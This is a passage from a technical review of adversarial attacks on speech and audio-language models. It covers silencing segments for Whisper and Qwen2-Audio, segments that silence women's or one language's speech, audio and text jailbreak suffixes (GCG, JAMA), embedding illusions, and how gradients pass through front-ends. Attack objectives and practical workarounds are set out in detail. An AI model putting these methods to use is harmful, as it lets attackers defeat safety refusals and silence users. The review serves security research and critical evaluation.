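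Their segment lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and has a peak amplitude of 0.02. They computed a separate segment for each of eight versions of Whisper, using 2,864 audiobook recordings. Each took between half an hour and eight and a half hours to compute on a data-centre graphics processor, depending on the model's size. On 2,939 new audiobook recordings, the segments silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of them, while random segments had no effect. The same segments silenced at least 92% of recordings of lectures, television and volunteers' voices.

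The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the largest version tested, the recordings where it failed normally had transcripts averaging 43 words, compared with 17 for the others. The segment still reduced that average from 43 words to 25. Raina and colleagues also measured how sensitive the first token was to each part of the input. In successful attacks on that version, the token was more than 20 times as sensitive to the segment as to the speech, while in failed attacks it was more sensitive to the speech.

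Raina and colleagues describe the segment as the end-of-text token turned into sound. A sound with that meaning should work for translation as well as transcription. That description fits the smallest multilingual model best. When it translated French, German, Russian or Korean into English, the segment they had computed for transcription still silenced at least 94% of recordings. For the medium-sized multilingual model, the figure fell to between 11% and 51%. However, the test changed the spoken language as well as the task, so it can't separate their effects.

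The segments also failed completely when Raina and colleagues tried them on other sizes of Whisper. They attribute this to the token having no natural sound, so that each model represents it differently. To test this, they compared the token's position among the models' word vectors with the positions of ordinary words. By the researchers' own threshold, the positions were similar enough for a segment to transfer in four of the six pairs of multilingual models. No segment did, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

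Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that the attack still worked on two small English-only versions of Whisper when they reduced the perturbation's peak amplitude to 0.005 and its length to about 0.4 seconds. It was most effective at the very start of the recording. They also tried a looser objective that rewards an end-of-text token anywhere among the first few tokens. This raised the share of silenced recordings from 80% to 98% on the smaller model but lowered it from 95% to 23% on the larger one, where the optimisation had not converged. Most of their results come from single runs, so small differences between settings mean little.

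### Silencing speech-text models

Ma and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, which needed longer segments than Whisper. The results also depend on whether the model uses greedy decoding or beam search. Beam search follows several candidate replies at once (five in these tests) and returns the one with the best overall score.

| Length of segment | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
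|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

*Share of recordings silenced, from Ma and colleagues.*

Ma and colleagues blame Granite-Speech's default scoring, which favours longer replies. A longer candidate can then outscore an empty reply even if the end token was the most probable first token. An attacker who optimises only the first token may therefore fail because of a setting unrelated to security.

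They computed the segment for Qwen2-Audio on English audiobooks, with an instruction to transcribe. With the same instruction, the 3.2-second version silenced at least 96.7% of recordings in three other English collections and between 92% and 98% of recordings in French, Japanese and Chinese, but only 74% in German. Changing the instruction usually made little difference in English, though the segment silenced only 85% of a set of English lectures when the instruction was to identify the speaker's gender. With that instruction, it silenced 78% of the Chinese recordings. With an instruction to translate German speech into French, it silenced 59% of recordings.

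### Overriding the written instruction

An attacker can try to make the model do a different task by keeping the original instruction in the input and changing the target output. Ma and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, and trained a segment to make the model produce an English transcript instead. As targets, they tried both transcripts written by people and the model's own transcripts of the same recordings.

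Without the attack, a language detector gave French an average probability of 81% in the model's replies. With either segment, English averaged at least 96%. The replies were also good transcripts. Their word error rate was 6.3% for the segment trained on the model's own output, compared with 5.2% when the model was simply asked to transcribe. Results were almost the same for an instruction to translate into Chinese, which the training had not included. Ma and colleagues report over 95% success in silencing and overriding, but the figure for overriding is the detector's average probability, not the share of replies that were in English.

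A further test suggests that the two segments work differently. Ma and colleagues asked the model to name the speaker's gender and to answer in French. With the segment trained on the model's own transcripts, the model named the gender correctly 91.5% of the time, about as often as without an attack, but answered mostly in English. The segment trained on human transcripts often made the model transcribe instead, and accuracy fell to 56%. Both segments were less effective against an instruction to answer in Chinese, where English averaged only about 60%. Both can defeat an instruction to translate, but neither controls the model whatever its instruction.

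### Segments that respond to the speaker

A universal segment can also be selective. Ma and colleagues computed one to make Qwen2-Audio output the end token for recordings from one group of speakers and its normal transcript for everyone else. The attacker needs to know each speaker's gender or language only while computing the segment. Afterwards, the attacker adds the same segment to the start of every recording, and the model outputs a transcript or nothing depending on how it processes the speaker's voice.

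| Group to silence | Group to spare | Share of the first group silenced | Word error rate of the spared group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 92.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 4.5% → 6.6% |
| English | French | 85.4% | 10.3% → 12.6% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 5.6% → 19.0% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 9.9% → 10.3% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 5.6% → 14.9% |

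*From Ma and colleagues. Error rates for Chinese may count characters instead of words.*

The segment aimed at women also silenced 14.7% of the men. Ma and colleagues found that the higher the probability the model assigned to a voice being male, the longer the transcript tended to be. Some of the errors therefore affect people whose voices the model does not clearly classify as male or female.

The language-based attacks more than doubled the word error rate for English when English was the language to spare. Ma and colleagues conclude that the attacks did not significantly affect the spared language, which holds for French and Chinese but not for English. Someone checking the service's transcripts could notice the added errors, so the attack is less discreet than one would infer from the silencing rates.

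### A universal jailbreak from 66 sentences

Jailbreaks have to work across requests as well as recordings. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, left the request out of the optimisation altogether. They gave the model a recording with an empty text prompt and adjusted the sound to make 66 derogatory sentences t₁ … t₆₆ more likely:

L(x) = −Σₖ log P( tₖ | x, empty prompt ).

The sentences insult one demographic group, one gender and humanity in general. Because the optimisation uses no request, it has to find a sound that makes hostile language more likely whatever text comes with it. The attacker can then pair the recording with any written request.

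Gupta and colleagues tested only SALMONN-7B, which combines Whisper's encoder and a second encoder for other sounds with the language model Vicuna. They assembled 140 harmful requests, in seven categories, that the model refused without an attack. Most experiments used only the 60 requests related to hate. The best recording succeeded on 65% of requests about the groups named in the target sentences. Attacks also succeeded on requests involving other kinds of harm, such as illegal activity and violence. The model still answered most of 20 simple reasoning questions correctly.

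Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the attack carries over to new recordings. They computed a one-second segment, with a peak of 0.1, on four recordings and placed it before a fifth, repeating this until each recording had been left out once. The attack succeeded between 20% and 37% of the time, with an average of 28%. Perturbations fitted individually to two of the recordings, a song and a child's question about mountains, succeeded 40% and 33% of the time, compared with 25% and 23% for the universal segments. A segment computed on all five recordings succeeded 40% of the time when played on its own.

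These rates are modest, and random noise alone achieved 8%. The judge, another language model, was told to count a reply as toxic if it contained a false claim or a political opinion, so some successes may be ordinary mistakes. Five carriers are also very few compared with the thousands of recordings used for the silencing segments.

Limiting the perturbation's loudness did not consistently weaken the attack. One perturbation with a limit of 0.001, which Gupta and colleagues could not hear, succeeded 57% of the time. But the average success rate across all attacks with a loudness limit was 18%, and results varied too much between recordings to show much about how success depends on loudness.

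### Degraded audio

Gupta and colleagues then degraded nine of the attacked recordings, whose success averaged 30%. Two of the nine used universal segments.

- Silencing short stretches of the recording lowered the average by 7 points.
- Removing frequencies outside a chosen range raised it by 1.5 points.
- Removing noise with a standard algorithm lowered it by 9 points.
- Playing the sound through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone in a quiet room lowered it by 17 points, to about 13%.

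The inaudible perturbation weakened most, falling from 57% to 13% after the phone recording. The universal segments fell less, from 25% to 18% and from 23% to 10%, and noise removal did not weaken them. They may be sturdier because they are louder, or because they had to work when placed before several recordings. With 60 requests, each reply accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. *AudioJailbreak*, which *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) cites as an earlier universal attack, was designed for playback through the air.

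### What the sound contains

Gupta and colleagues used SALMONN's encoders to examine how the model might be processing the audio. At each stage of the optimisation, they transcribed the recording with Whisper and recorded the labels that the second encoder's classifier gave it. To a person, the added sound is mostly meaningless noise. But when they set no limit on its loudness, Whisper transcribed it as speech, often in the first person and full of hostile language. Over about 100 rounds, the song's transcript changed from its lyrics to the words of a self-declared bigot. The classifier also began to list speech among its labels. At some points, the attack became more successful just as the transcript became more hostile.

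Gupta and colleagues suggest that the sound gives the model a hostile character to play. This is plausible because the target sentences are hostile, but it can't be the whole explanation. Their quiet perturbations didn't change the transcript or the labels, yet still succeeded on 7% to 40% of requests. Hidden speech seems to be one way to jailbreak the model, but not the only one. A filter that looked for hostile words in a transcript would miss the quiet attacks.

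### Choosing which frequencies to change

Wang and colleagues consider a universal perturbation that is always on, so it also affects harmless speech. If it spoils ordinary transcripts, users will notice. Their method, gradient-ratio masking, searches for frequencies that matter for the jailbreak but not for speech recognition.

The method works on the 128 bands of the log-mel spectrogram. For each band k, Wang and colleagues add up the absolute gradients of two losses over the part of the recording that contains speech. One loss measures how far the model is from a compliant opening phrase, and the other how far Whisper is from the correct transcript. The band's score is

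score(k) = G_jailbreak(k) / ( G_transcript(k) + a small constant ).

The constant prevents division by zero. Wang and colleagues combine the scores from all the training recordings, keep the top 48 bands, and compute one perturbation confined to those bands. An extra term in the loss keeps the encoder's summary of the recording close to the original. They used 416 spoken requests from AdvBench for training and the other 104 for testing, and measured word error rates on 500 ordinary audiobook clips.

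| Perturbation on Qwen2-Audio | Jailbreak success | Word error rate on ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 3.0% |
| 48 bands with the best scores | 92.3% | 3.6% |
| 48 bands chosen at random | 82.7% | 4.1% |
| All 128 bands | 78.9% | 13.7% |

Changing every band made the attack less successful and easier to notice. Wang and colleagues think that a perturbation across all bands distorts the request, so the model answers some other question. Most of the improvement in intelligibility comes from using fewer bands, since choosing them at random does almost as well as choosing them by score. The scores matter more for success, where using them instead of a random choice makes the attack work on about ten more of the 104 requests.

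The extra term in the loss reduces the word error rate but also makes the attack less successful. Without it, success on Qwen2-Audio rises to 94.2% and the word error rate rises to 4.0%. The complete method had an average success rate of 88.5% across four models. It raised the average word error rate from 6.3% to 10.5% and lowered another language model's rating of answers to harmless questions from 6.7 to 6.3 out of 10.

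Qwen2.5-Omni was an important exception to the average. Changing 96 bands gave only 26% success, so Wang and colleagues changed all 128. Success rose to 87.5%, but the word error rate also rose from 6.3% to 16.0%, and the attack was conspicuous.

The written prompt also contributes to the success rates. It requires the model to answer strictly, in at least five detailed steps, and to begin with the same compliant phrase that the perturbation is trained to produce. Random noise in the selected bands succeeded only 21% of the time on Qwen2-Audio, so the optimised perturbation contributes a great deal too. But the experiment doesn't show how well the perturbation would work with a neutral prompt, or when the attacker can't choose the user's instructions.

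Wang and colleagues got their jailbreak results by altering the spectrogram inside the model's own processing, not the waveform. When they converted the altered spectrograms back into sound to measure quality, the speech remained highly intelligible. But an attacker who can only submit a sound file would have to find a waveform that produces the same spectrogram, and the conversion might lose some of the changes the attack depends on.

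## What changes when audio and text are perturbed together?

A user attempting a jailbreak normally writes the text as well as supplying the audio, and can compute changes to both. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as a set of perturbations, one for each type of input, each with its own budget. For text, the budget can limit the number of tokens the attacker adds or replaces. Audio and text also need different search methods.

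### Searching for text one token at a time

Projected gradient descent doesn't work on tokens, because it makes small changes to the input and a token can only be replaced whole. There are too many possible replacements to try them all. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a string of 16 tokens allows 2.4 million single-token changes, and testing each one takes a pass through the model.

One way round this is to treat the tokens as continuous during the search and convert them back at the end. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) mentions this approach in its account of attacks on text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues tried two such methods on the language model Vicuna, and neither ever made it produce the exact target text. Their own method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG),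 did so for 88 of 100 targets.

GCG adds a suffix of meaningless tokens to the attacker's request and improves it step by step. It uses the gradient only to propose replacements, and then tests them. The gradient comes from writing each token as a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Let g(v) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the entry for token v. Replacing token u with token v lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in the loss is

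g(v) − g(u).

The term g(u) is the same for every candidate at a given position, so the attacker can rank the candidates by g(v) alone, lowest first. One backward pass gives this ranking for the whole vocabulary at every position.

The prediction is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Suppose that the loss is currently 2.0 and the gradient proposes three replacements:

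| Replacement | Predicted loss | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.9 |

*A constructed example.*

GCG tests all three candidates and chooses B, whereas an attacker using the gradient alone would choose A and make the attack worse. In practice, GCG draws a random batch from the best-ranked candidates at all positions, tests each one, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The loss sometimes rises from one step to the next because even the best candidate in a batch can be worse than the current suffix.

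*Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of ranking replacements by gradient to HotFlip, which changed individual characters to mislead text classifiers. AutoPrompt, a closer forerunner of GCG, chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG considers every position at each step. GCG reached 88% on a test where AutoPrompt reached 25%.

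As in attacks on audio, the target is an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues explain that the restatement matters for text because, if the target were only a word such as "Sure", the search could succeed with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke instead.

A suffix can also work on requests it was not optimised on. Zou and colleagues optimised theirs over several requests, adding a new one whenever the suffix succeeded on those already included. Huang, Shah and colleagues, in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, later found that even a suffix computed for one request on one model can carry over to others. By contrast, Peri and colleagues' audio perturbations were no more effective than random noise when applied to a different spoken question.

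### One loss for sound and text

Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow combined the two searches in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*. They call the result JAMA, for joint audio-text multimodal attack. The harmful request is written text, and the recording is an unrelated carrier. Given J requests q₁ … q_J with target openings r₁ … r_J, the attack looks for one audio perturbation δ and one text suffix S that minimise

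L(δ, S) = −(1/J) · Σⱼ log P( rⱼ | x + δ, qⱼ, S ).

In each round, the attack takes a PGD step on the audio, then a GCG step on the suffix, testing every candidate suffix together with the updated audio. This optimises the audio and suffix for each other. After 1,000 rounds, the attack returns the pair with the lowest loss.

The experiments covered four models that accept audio and text, namely Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, the smaller Gemma 3n, and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3. There were four carriers: a man reading an audiobook, a man and a woman in separate telephone conversations, and a piece of music. Each run used eight requests drawn at random from the first 40 in AdvBench to compute the attack, and the 480 that follow to test it. Every experiment was repeated with five random seeds, and the lengths of the suffix and the recording were varied. The audio budget was 0.001.

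Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as a jailbreak or not. Dingeto and colleagues got higher success rates from a version of LlamaGuard than from a stricter scorer, so the rates measured here with Llama Guard 3 may be too high. Krishnan and colleagues say that a simple search for refusal phrases showed the same trends, but such a search is an even weaker test of whether a reply is harmful.

### How much the combination adds

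By itself, the text attack with a 16-token suffix succeeded on 90.9% of requests to Qwen2-Audio and 59% of requests to Qwen2.5-Omni. On Gemma 3n, even a 64-token suffix succeeded on only 3% of requests. The audio attack alone was consistently weaker than the text attack.

Perturbing audio and text together raised the success rate on all four models. Krishnan and colleagues report that the joint attack was 1.5 to 20 times as successful as attacks on one input. These multiples depend heavily on the success rate of the single-input attack. The twentyfold increase must come from a setting where that rate was 5% or less, while Qwen2-Audio's starting rate of 90.9% could grow by a tenth at most. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the best joint attack reached 79%, which is 20 percentage points higher than the 16-token suffix alone, or 1.3 times its rate.

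Such settings still matter because a developer who tested only one input at a time would consider the model safe. In the clearest case, Gemma 3n, neither attack had much effect separately, but together they produced jailbreaks once the recording was four or eight seconds long. This effect was strong only when the carrier was music. On the Qwen models, the audio attack helped most when the text suffix had four or eight tokens and was too short to succeed reliably by itself.

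An appendix explains how the researchers arrived at these settings. At first, the joint attack added little or nothing on Qwen2-Audio and Gemma 3n. They guessed that the suffix was overpowering the audio on Qwen2-Audio, so they shortened it until the combination began to show a benefit. For Gemma 3n, they lengthened the recordings. The published grids cover many combinations of lengths, which makes it harder to report only favourable results, but the benefit is specific to a range that the researchers searched for.

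The comparison also lacks a control that pairs the optimised suffix with an unaltered carrier. The text-only baseline has no carrier, so the joint attack adds both a recording and the computed perturbation within it. In early trials on Qwen2-Audio, described in the same appendix, adding silence or random noise to hand-written jailbreaks made them more successful, and longer noise worked better. This had no effect on Google's Gemini models. Some of the joint attack's advantage on Qwen2-Audio may therefore come from the presence of any audio, and the missing control would show whether it does.

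Gemma 3n's resistance to text attacks is also uncertain. At each step, the search kept the 16 best-ranked replacements per position and tested only 32 candidates, so a wider search might have found a suffix that worked without audio.

### Why the audio is weak alone

The weak audio results seem to conflict with Peri and colleagues' *SpeechGuard*, where perturbations of the same kind succeeded more than 93% of the time. Both sets of experiments limited the change to each audio sample to 0.001, so loudness doesn't explain the difference. The tasks, however, were very different.

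In *SpeechGuard*, the request was spoken, so the perturbation was added to the words the model was supposed to refuse and could change how the model represented them. Here, the request is text. According to Wang and colleagues' description of such models, perturbing the sound changes only the audio part of the language model's input and leaves the written request intact. The perturbation can affect the reply only if the model takes the irrelevant recording into account when answering the request.

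Peri and colleagues also computed a new perturbation for every recording, whereas Krishnan and colleagues computed one on eight requests and tried it on 480 others. Gupta and colleagues' experiments on SALMONN were closer to Krishnan and colleagues' setup, with written requests and unrelated carriers, and their attacks with a loudness limit averaged only 18% success. The need to cover unseen requests probably doesn't fully explain the weakness, though. Wang and colleagues' universal perturbation succeeded on 92% of new spoken requests to Qwen2-Audio, although they used a written prompt that demanded compliance and had direct access to the spectrogram.

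Krishnan and colleagues suggest a different reason, that the speech encoder dampens the perturbation. This may contribute, but it can't block attacks in general, because AdvWave-P's perturbation also had to pass through Qwen2-Audio's encoder and succeeded 77% of the time, though with a budget ten times as large and the request in the audio. No experiment has yet varied the position of the request, the number of requests and the model one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

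Music worked best as the carrier, perhaps because it covers a wider range of frequencies than a voice. After reading the replies, the researchers also suggested that the content of a speech recording can distract the model from complying. Longer recordings generally worked better, as an earlier study of Qwen models had found, although Gupta and colleagues saw no such trend on SALMONN.

### What the suffix and the sound each do

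To see which input drives the search, the researchers compared the size of the loss gradient for the suffix and for the audio, dividing each by the number of values in that input. The suffix had the larger gradient at first, but its share then declined. The loss on Qwen2.5-Omni followed the same pattern, falling sharply at the start, as in a GCG attack, and then slowly and steadily, as in a PGD attack.

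The change in the ratio of the two gradients over time is more informative than its value. Token embeddings and air pressure have different units, so their gradients have no natural common scale. Dividing each gradient's length by its number of values also favours the suffix, because the length tends to grow only with the square root of that number, and a recording has a great many values.

Krishnan and colleagues then examined the vectors in the model's last layer under four conditions: no attack, the full joint attack, its suffix alone, and its audio alone. With long suffixes and recordings, the vectors formed a separate group for each condition. On the strongest attacks, a simple linear classifier separated the four conditions with 99% accuracy using just two numbers per input. They conclude that the suffix and the audio exploit partly independent weaknesses.

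That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The four conditions have visibly different inputs, and a harmless suffix or an ordinary recording might also produce separate groups. The researchers found no clear boundary between joint attacks that succeeded and those that failed. The audio alone also moved the vectors further from their normal position than the suffix alone did, although the audio was the weaker attack. Distance from the normal position is therefore a poor guide to success. The better evidence for independence is that the two together can defeat Gemma 3n when neither can alone.

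### Computing one after the other

If the suffix has most of its effect early in the optimization, the attacker can compute it first. The sequential version, SAMA, runs 1,000 steps of GCG with no audio, fixes the best suffix, and then runs 1,000 steps of PGD on the audio with that suffix in the prompt.

This took between a quarter and a sixth of the computing time with an eight-token suffix and four seconds of sound. The saving comes from the GCG stage, which tests many candidates at every step. On Qwen2-Audio, where each audio vector covers 40 milliseconds, four seconds of sound add 100 vectors to every test, probably more than the written request and suffix together.

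The sequential attack's success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average than the joint attack's, and the gap narrowed as the suffix grew. The sequential attack sometimes did better, and on Gemma 3n with the telephone conversations it led by 20% in the best settings. The researchers suspect that the two searches can interfere with each other when they run together, but they haven't tested this.

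The joint attack is therefore strong mainly because both perturbations are present, not because they are computed simultaneously. An attacker who already has a working suffix can compute a recording to go with it. A model that has passed a test against text suffixes may still fail when someone adds audio designed for those suffixes.

Krishnan and colleagues tested no defences, and nobody else seems to have published a test of one against either version of their attack. A filter might catch the meaningless suffix, or noise removal might weaken the sound, but it isn't clear whether blocking only one of them would stop the attack. The researchers removed each in turn to study the model's internal vectors, but didn't report how often the attack succeeded with only the other.

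Most other attacks from 2026 still perturb only the sound. Fang and colleagues explicitly hold the text prompt fixed. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that process sound, vision and text, also alters only the audio, but its combined attack tries to change how the model uses its other inputs. The attack's loss is an equally weighted sum of six terms, which cover the probability of the output, the encoder's representation of the sound, the model's internal states, and how the model divides its attention between inputs.

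### Moving a sound towards a chosen text

Some models, such as ImageBind and AudioCLIP, connect sound and text more directly. They have a separate encoder for each type of input, but all the encoders produce vectors in one shared space. Training places matching inputs close together, so a recording of a barking dog lies near the text "a dog barking". Other software can then use the vectors to label a sound, search a collection, or generate a description. These models mostly deal with everyday sounds, and an attack on them makes the software treat one sound as another. This is not a jailbreak, because the models have no refusals to overcome.

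Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked the shared space itself. Let f(x) be the vector for a recording and h(y) the vector for a text that the attacker chooses. Their illusion attack uses PGD to minimise

L(δ) = 1 − cos( f(x + δ), h(y) ),

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The attacker needs the encoders but doesn't need to know what software will use the result. Matching sounds and texts are normally only loosely aligned, so the perturbed recording can end up closer to the chosen text than any genuine recording is. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time when the software had to choose a label.

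Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, changed the target. Their attack, CrossFire, first uses a generator to turn the chosen text into a sound, and then moves the carrier's vector towards the vector of that sound. It minimises the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling them to length 1. For such vectors,

squared distance = 2 − 2 · cosine,

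so this is equivalent to the illusion attack's loss, and the real difference is the target. (The printed formula divides by the squared length, which would not give vectors of length 1 and is presumably a slip.)

Dou and colleagues chose the text "A tiger is barking" and perturbed 100 recordings from AudioCaps, a collection of everyday sounds. They passed the results to PandaGPT, a language model that accepts ImageBind's vectors, and to an image generator. They counted an attack on PandaGPT as successful if the text it generated contained the word "tiger".

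| Budget | Illusion attack, text | CrossFire, text | Illusion attack, images | CrossFire, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7% | 19% | 12% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 76% | 19% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 86% | 76% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 89% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 90% | 87% | 97% |

*Success rates from Dou and colleagues.*

CrossFire's advantage is greatest for quiet perturbations. However, the audio results only test whether the generated text mentions a single animal, which is an easy standard. In a test on photographs where the target contained a dog and a ball, at most 22% of the generated texts mentioned both. Dou and colleagues also tried removing noise from the attacked recordings with a diffusion model. At a budget of 0.05, CrossFire's success with text fell only from 86% to 81%, even though the attack was not designed to counter this defence.

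### Aiming at a meaning instead of a sentence

An attacker may not know how someone will phrase a search or a label. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, found that an illusion aimed at one sentence often fails when the wording changes. Their proxy targeted attack aims at many phrasings y₁ … y_N at once and also tries to keep the result near M ordinary recordings z₁ … z_M related to the target:

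L(δ) = 1 − (1/N) · Σⱼ cos( f(x + δ), h(yⱼ) ) + α · (1/M) · Σᵢ ‖ f(x + δ) − f(zᵢ) ‖.

The first part works like a universal perturbation, but averages over targets instead of carriers. The last part helps the recording evade detection. The encoders share a space, but sounds and texts tend to occupy different regions of it, so a simple statistical test can flag a recording that lands among the texts as an outlier. The weight α balances matching the text against looking normal.

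The researchers derive this trade-off for a simplified case. Let g be the distance between the centre of the ordinary recordings and the centre of the target texts, r the distance that the attacker can move from the recordings' centre without detection, and s the spread of the target texts. The lowest average squared distance to the targets is then

( max(g − r, 0) )² + s.

The attacker's best strategy is to move in a straight line from the recordings towards the texts and stop at the detector's limit. If g is 0.8 and r is 0.3, a distance of 0.5 remains, which contributes 0.25 to the result. A stricter detector leaves the attacker further from the target, and more varied phrasing raises s, which no attack can reduce. The derivation assumes the attacker can choose any vector, but a real perturbation has to produce that vector through the encoder and within a budget.

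The audio experiments used a budget of 0.01. In one test, the software chose a text label for a sound, and in the other it searched for the best match:

| Task | Illusion attack | Proxy targeted attack | Illusion attack, with outlier detection | Proxy targeted attack, with outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a label | 100% | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| Searching | 0.3% | 65% | under 0.1% | 48% |

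*Success rates from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, on the XmediaNet collection.*

Outlier detection was the only defence tried on audio. It worked well against the older attack but was much less effective against one designed to evade this kind of detector.

In their tests on images, CrossFire succeeded far less often than the illusion attack when the software chose a label, averaging 35% against 93%. This reverses Dou and colleagues' ranking, probably because they gave the vectors to generators. Choosing a label means comparing a vector with texts, which favours an attack that aims at text directly. CrossFire's vectors resemble those of ordinary images, and outlier detection reduced its success only to 31%, while the illusion attack's fell to 20%.

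The proxy method's advantage is less consistent on other audio datasets. In tests of labelling AudioSet sounds with ImageBind, the illusion attack succeeded 8.8% of the time and the proxy method 9.9%, whereas both achieved 100% on XmediaNet. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. In searches on AudioCaps, the proxy method raised success from zero to 66% on ImageBind, but only from 6% to 23% on AudioCLIP.

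## How does an attack get its gradients through the speech front-end?

Projected gradient descent on a waveform needs a derivative for every stage between the audio samples and the language model. Let J₁ to J₆ be the matrices of derivatives for resampling, the Fourier transform, mel pooling, the logarithm, the encoder and the adapter. To a first approximation, a small perturbation δ changes the language model's audio vectors by

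J₆ J₅ J₄ J₃ J₂ J₁ δ.

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors, backpropagation multiplies it by the same matrices, transposed and in reverse order:

∇L = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ J₃ᵀ J₄ᵀ J₅ᵀ J₆ᵀ g.

If any stage discards a change to the audio, the attack gets no gradient for that change. Most speech-text models discard some kinds of change and let many others through. Models that convert sound into discrete tokens have an extra stage whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the audio is zero too.

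### From waveform to spectrogram

Resampling converts a recording to the model's input rate, usually 16,000 samples per second. Each output sample is a weighted sum of nearby input samples, and the weights filter out frequencies above 8,000 hertz, which can't be represented at that rate. Backpropagation uses the same weights to spread the gradient over the input samples, so the gradient also contains almost nothing above 8,000 hertz. Taking the gradient's sign adds some high frequencies back, because it turns a smooth curve into abrupt steps. The resampler removes these, which wastes part of the perturbation budget. An attacker can avoid this problem by perturbing audio that is already at 16,000 samples per second.

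The short-time Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency is present in each window. Whisper's windows are 400 samples long and start every 160 samples, so each sample falls in two or three of them and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. The transform itself is linear, but the front-end then keeps only the energy at each frequency. Let |X| be the amplitude of the speech at one frequency in one window, |D| that of the perturbation, and φ the difference in phase between them. The energy becomes

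|X|² + 2·|X|·|D|·cos φ + |D|².

When the perturbation is small, the middle term matters most. A perturbation in phase with the speech raises the energy, one half a cycle out lowers it, and one a quarter of a cycle out has almost no effect. The gradient therefore depends on the exact phase of the carrier, which helps explain why a perturbation fitted to one recording has so little effect on another.

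Mel pooling sums the energies at neighbouring frequencies with fixed weights, reducing 201 energies per window to 80 or 128 bands. Backpropagation distributes each band's gradient among its frequencies in proportion to those weights. Energy can move between frequencies in the same band without changing the total, so many perturbations give the encoder the same input.

The logarithm has the strongest effect on the gradient. The derivative of log M is 1/M, so the gradient is largest where the sound is quietest. Suppose a perturbation of amplitude 0.001 is in phase with the speech. Where the speech has amplitude 1, the energy rises by 0.2%. Where it has amplitude 0.01, the energy rises by 21%, and the change in the logarithm is about 95 times as large. Pauses and quiet frequencies therefore give an attacker the most influence, but they are also where a listener is most likely to notice added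 sound.

This sensitivity has a limit, because Whisper's software raises any value more than 80 decibels below the loudest point in the spectrogram to that level. Small changes below this floor have no effect, so their gradient is zero. A stretch of digital silence therefore gives an attacker no gradient until some noise is present. The attack in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* avoids this problem by starting from random noise within the budget.

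### Through the encoder and adapter

Whisper's encoder begins with two convolutions, the second of which halves the number of positions. Each output is computed from several spectrogram columns, so every column still contributes and receives gradient. In the attention layers that follow, every vector can depend on the whole recording. A single audio sample therefore receives gradient from vectors far away in time, and a change to one syllable can alter the representation of another.

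Adapters differ in what they preserve, but the three described here all have usable derivatives. Peng, Liu and colleagues describe them in *JALMBench* (2025), a comparison of jailbreaks on 12 speech-text models. Qwen2-Audio reduces Whisper's 50 vectors per second to 25 by pooling. If pooling takes the average of two vectors, opposite changes to them cancel, and each receives half the gradient. LLaMA-Omni places several consecutive vectors side by side and projects them into the language model's format, which can preserve differences between them. SALMONN uses a small attention network to summarise each third of a second.

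*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a speech encoder can amplify a small perturbation, whereas Krishnan and colleagues suggested that encoders dampen perturbations. In HuBERT, an encoder that learns from speech without transcripts, the cosine similarity between the vectors for clean and attacked speech fell from 0.881 at the input to 0.079 in the last layer. In Whisper, the early layers' vectors changed little, but the similarity fell to 0.854 in the last layer. The attack used both encoders and aimed to reduce this similarity, so the measurements don't show what happens to a perturbation with another goal.

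### When the software blocks the gradient

Some obstacles come only from how developers write the software. Many feature extractors use NumPy, a numerical library that doesn't keep the record of operations that backpropagation needs. The model's software therefore can't compute gradients back to the waveform, even though the spectrogram is correct and its formula has a derivative. Krishnan and colleagues solved this by rewriting the NumPy operations in PyTorch, which keeps that record, and they avoided models whose front-ends had a more fundamental obstacle.

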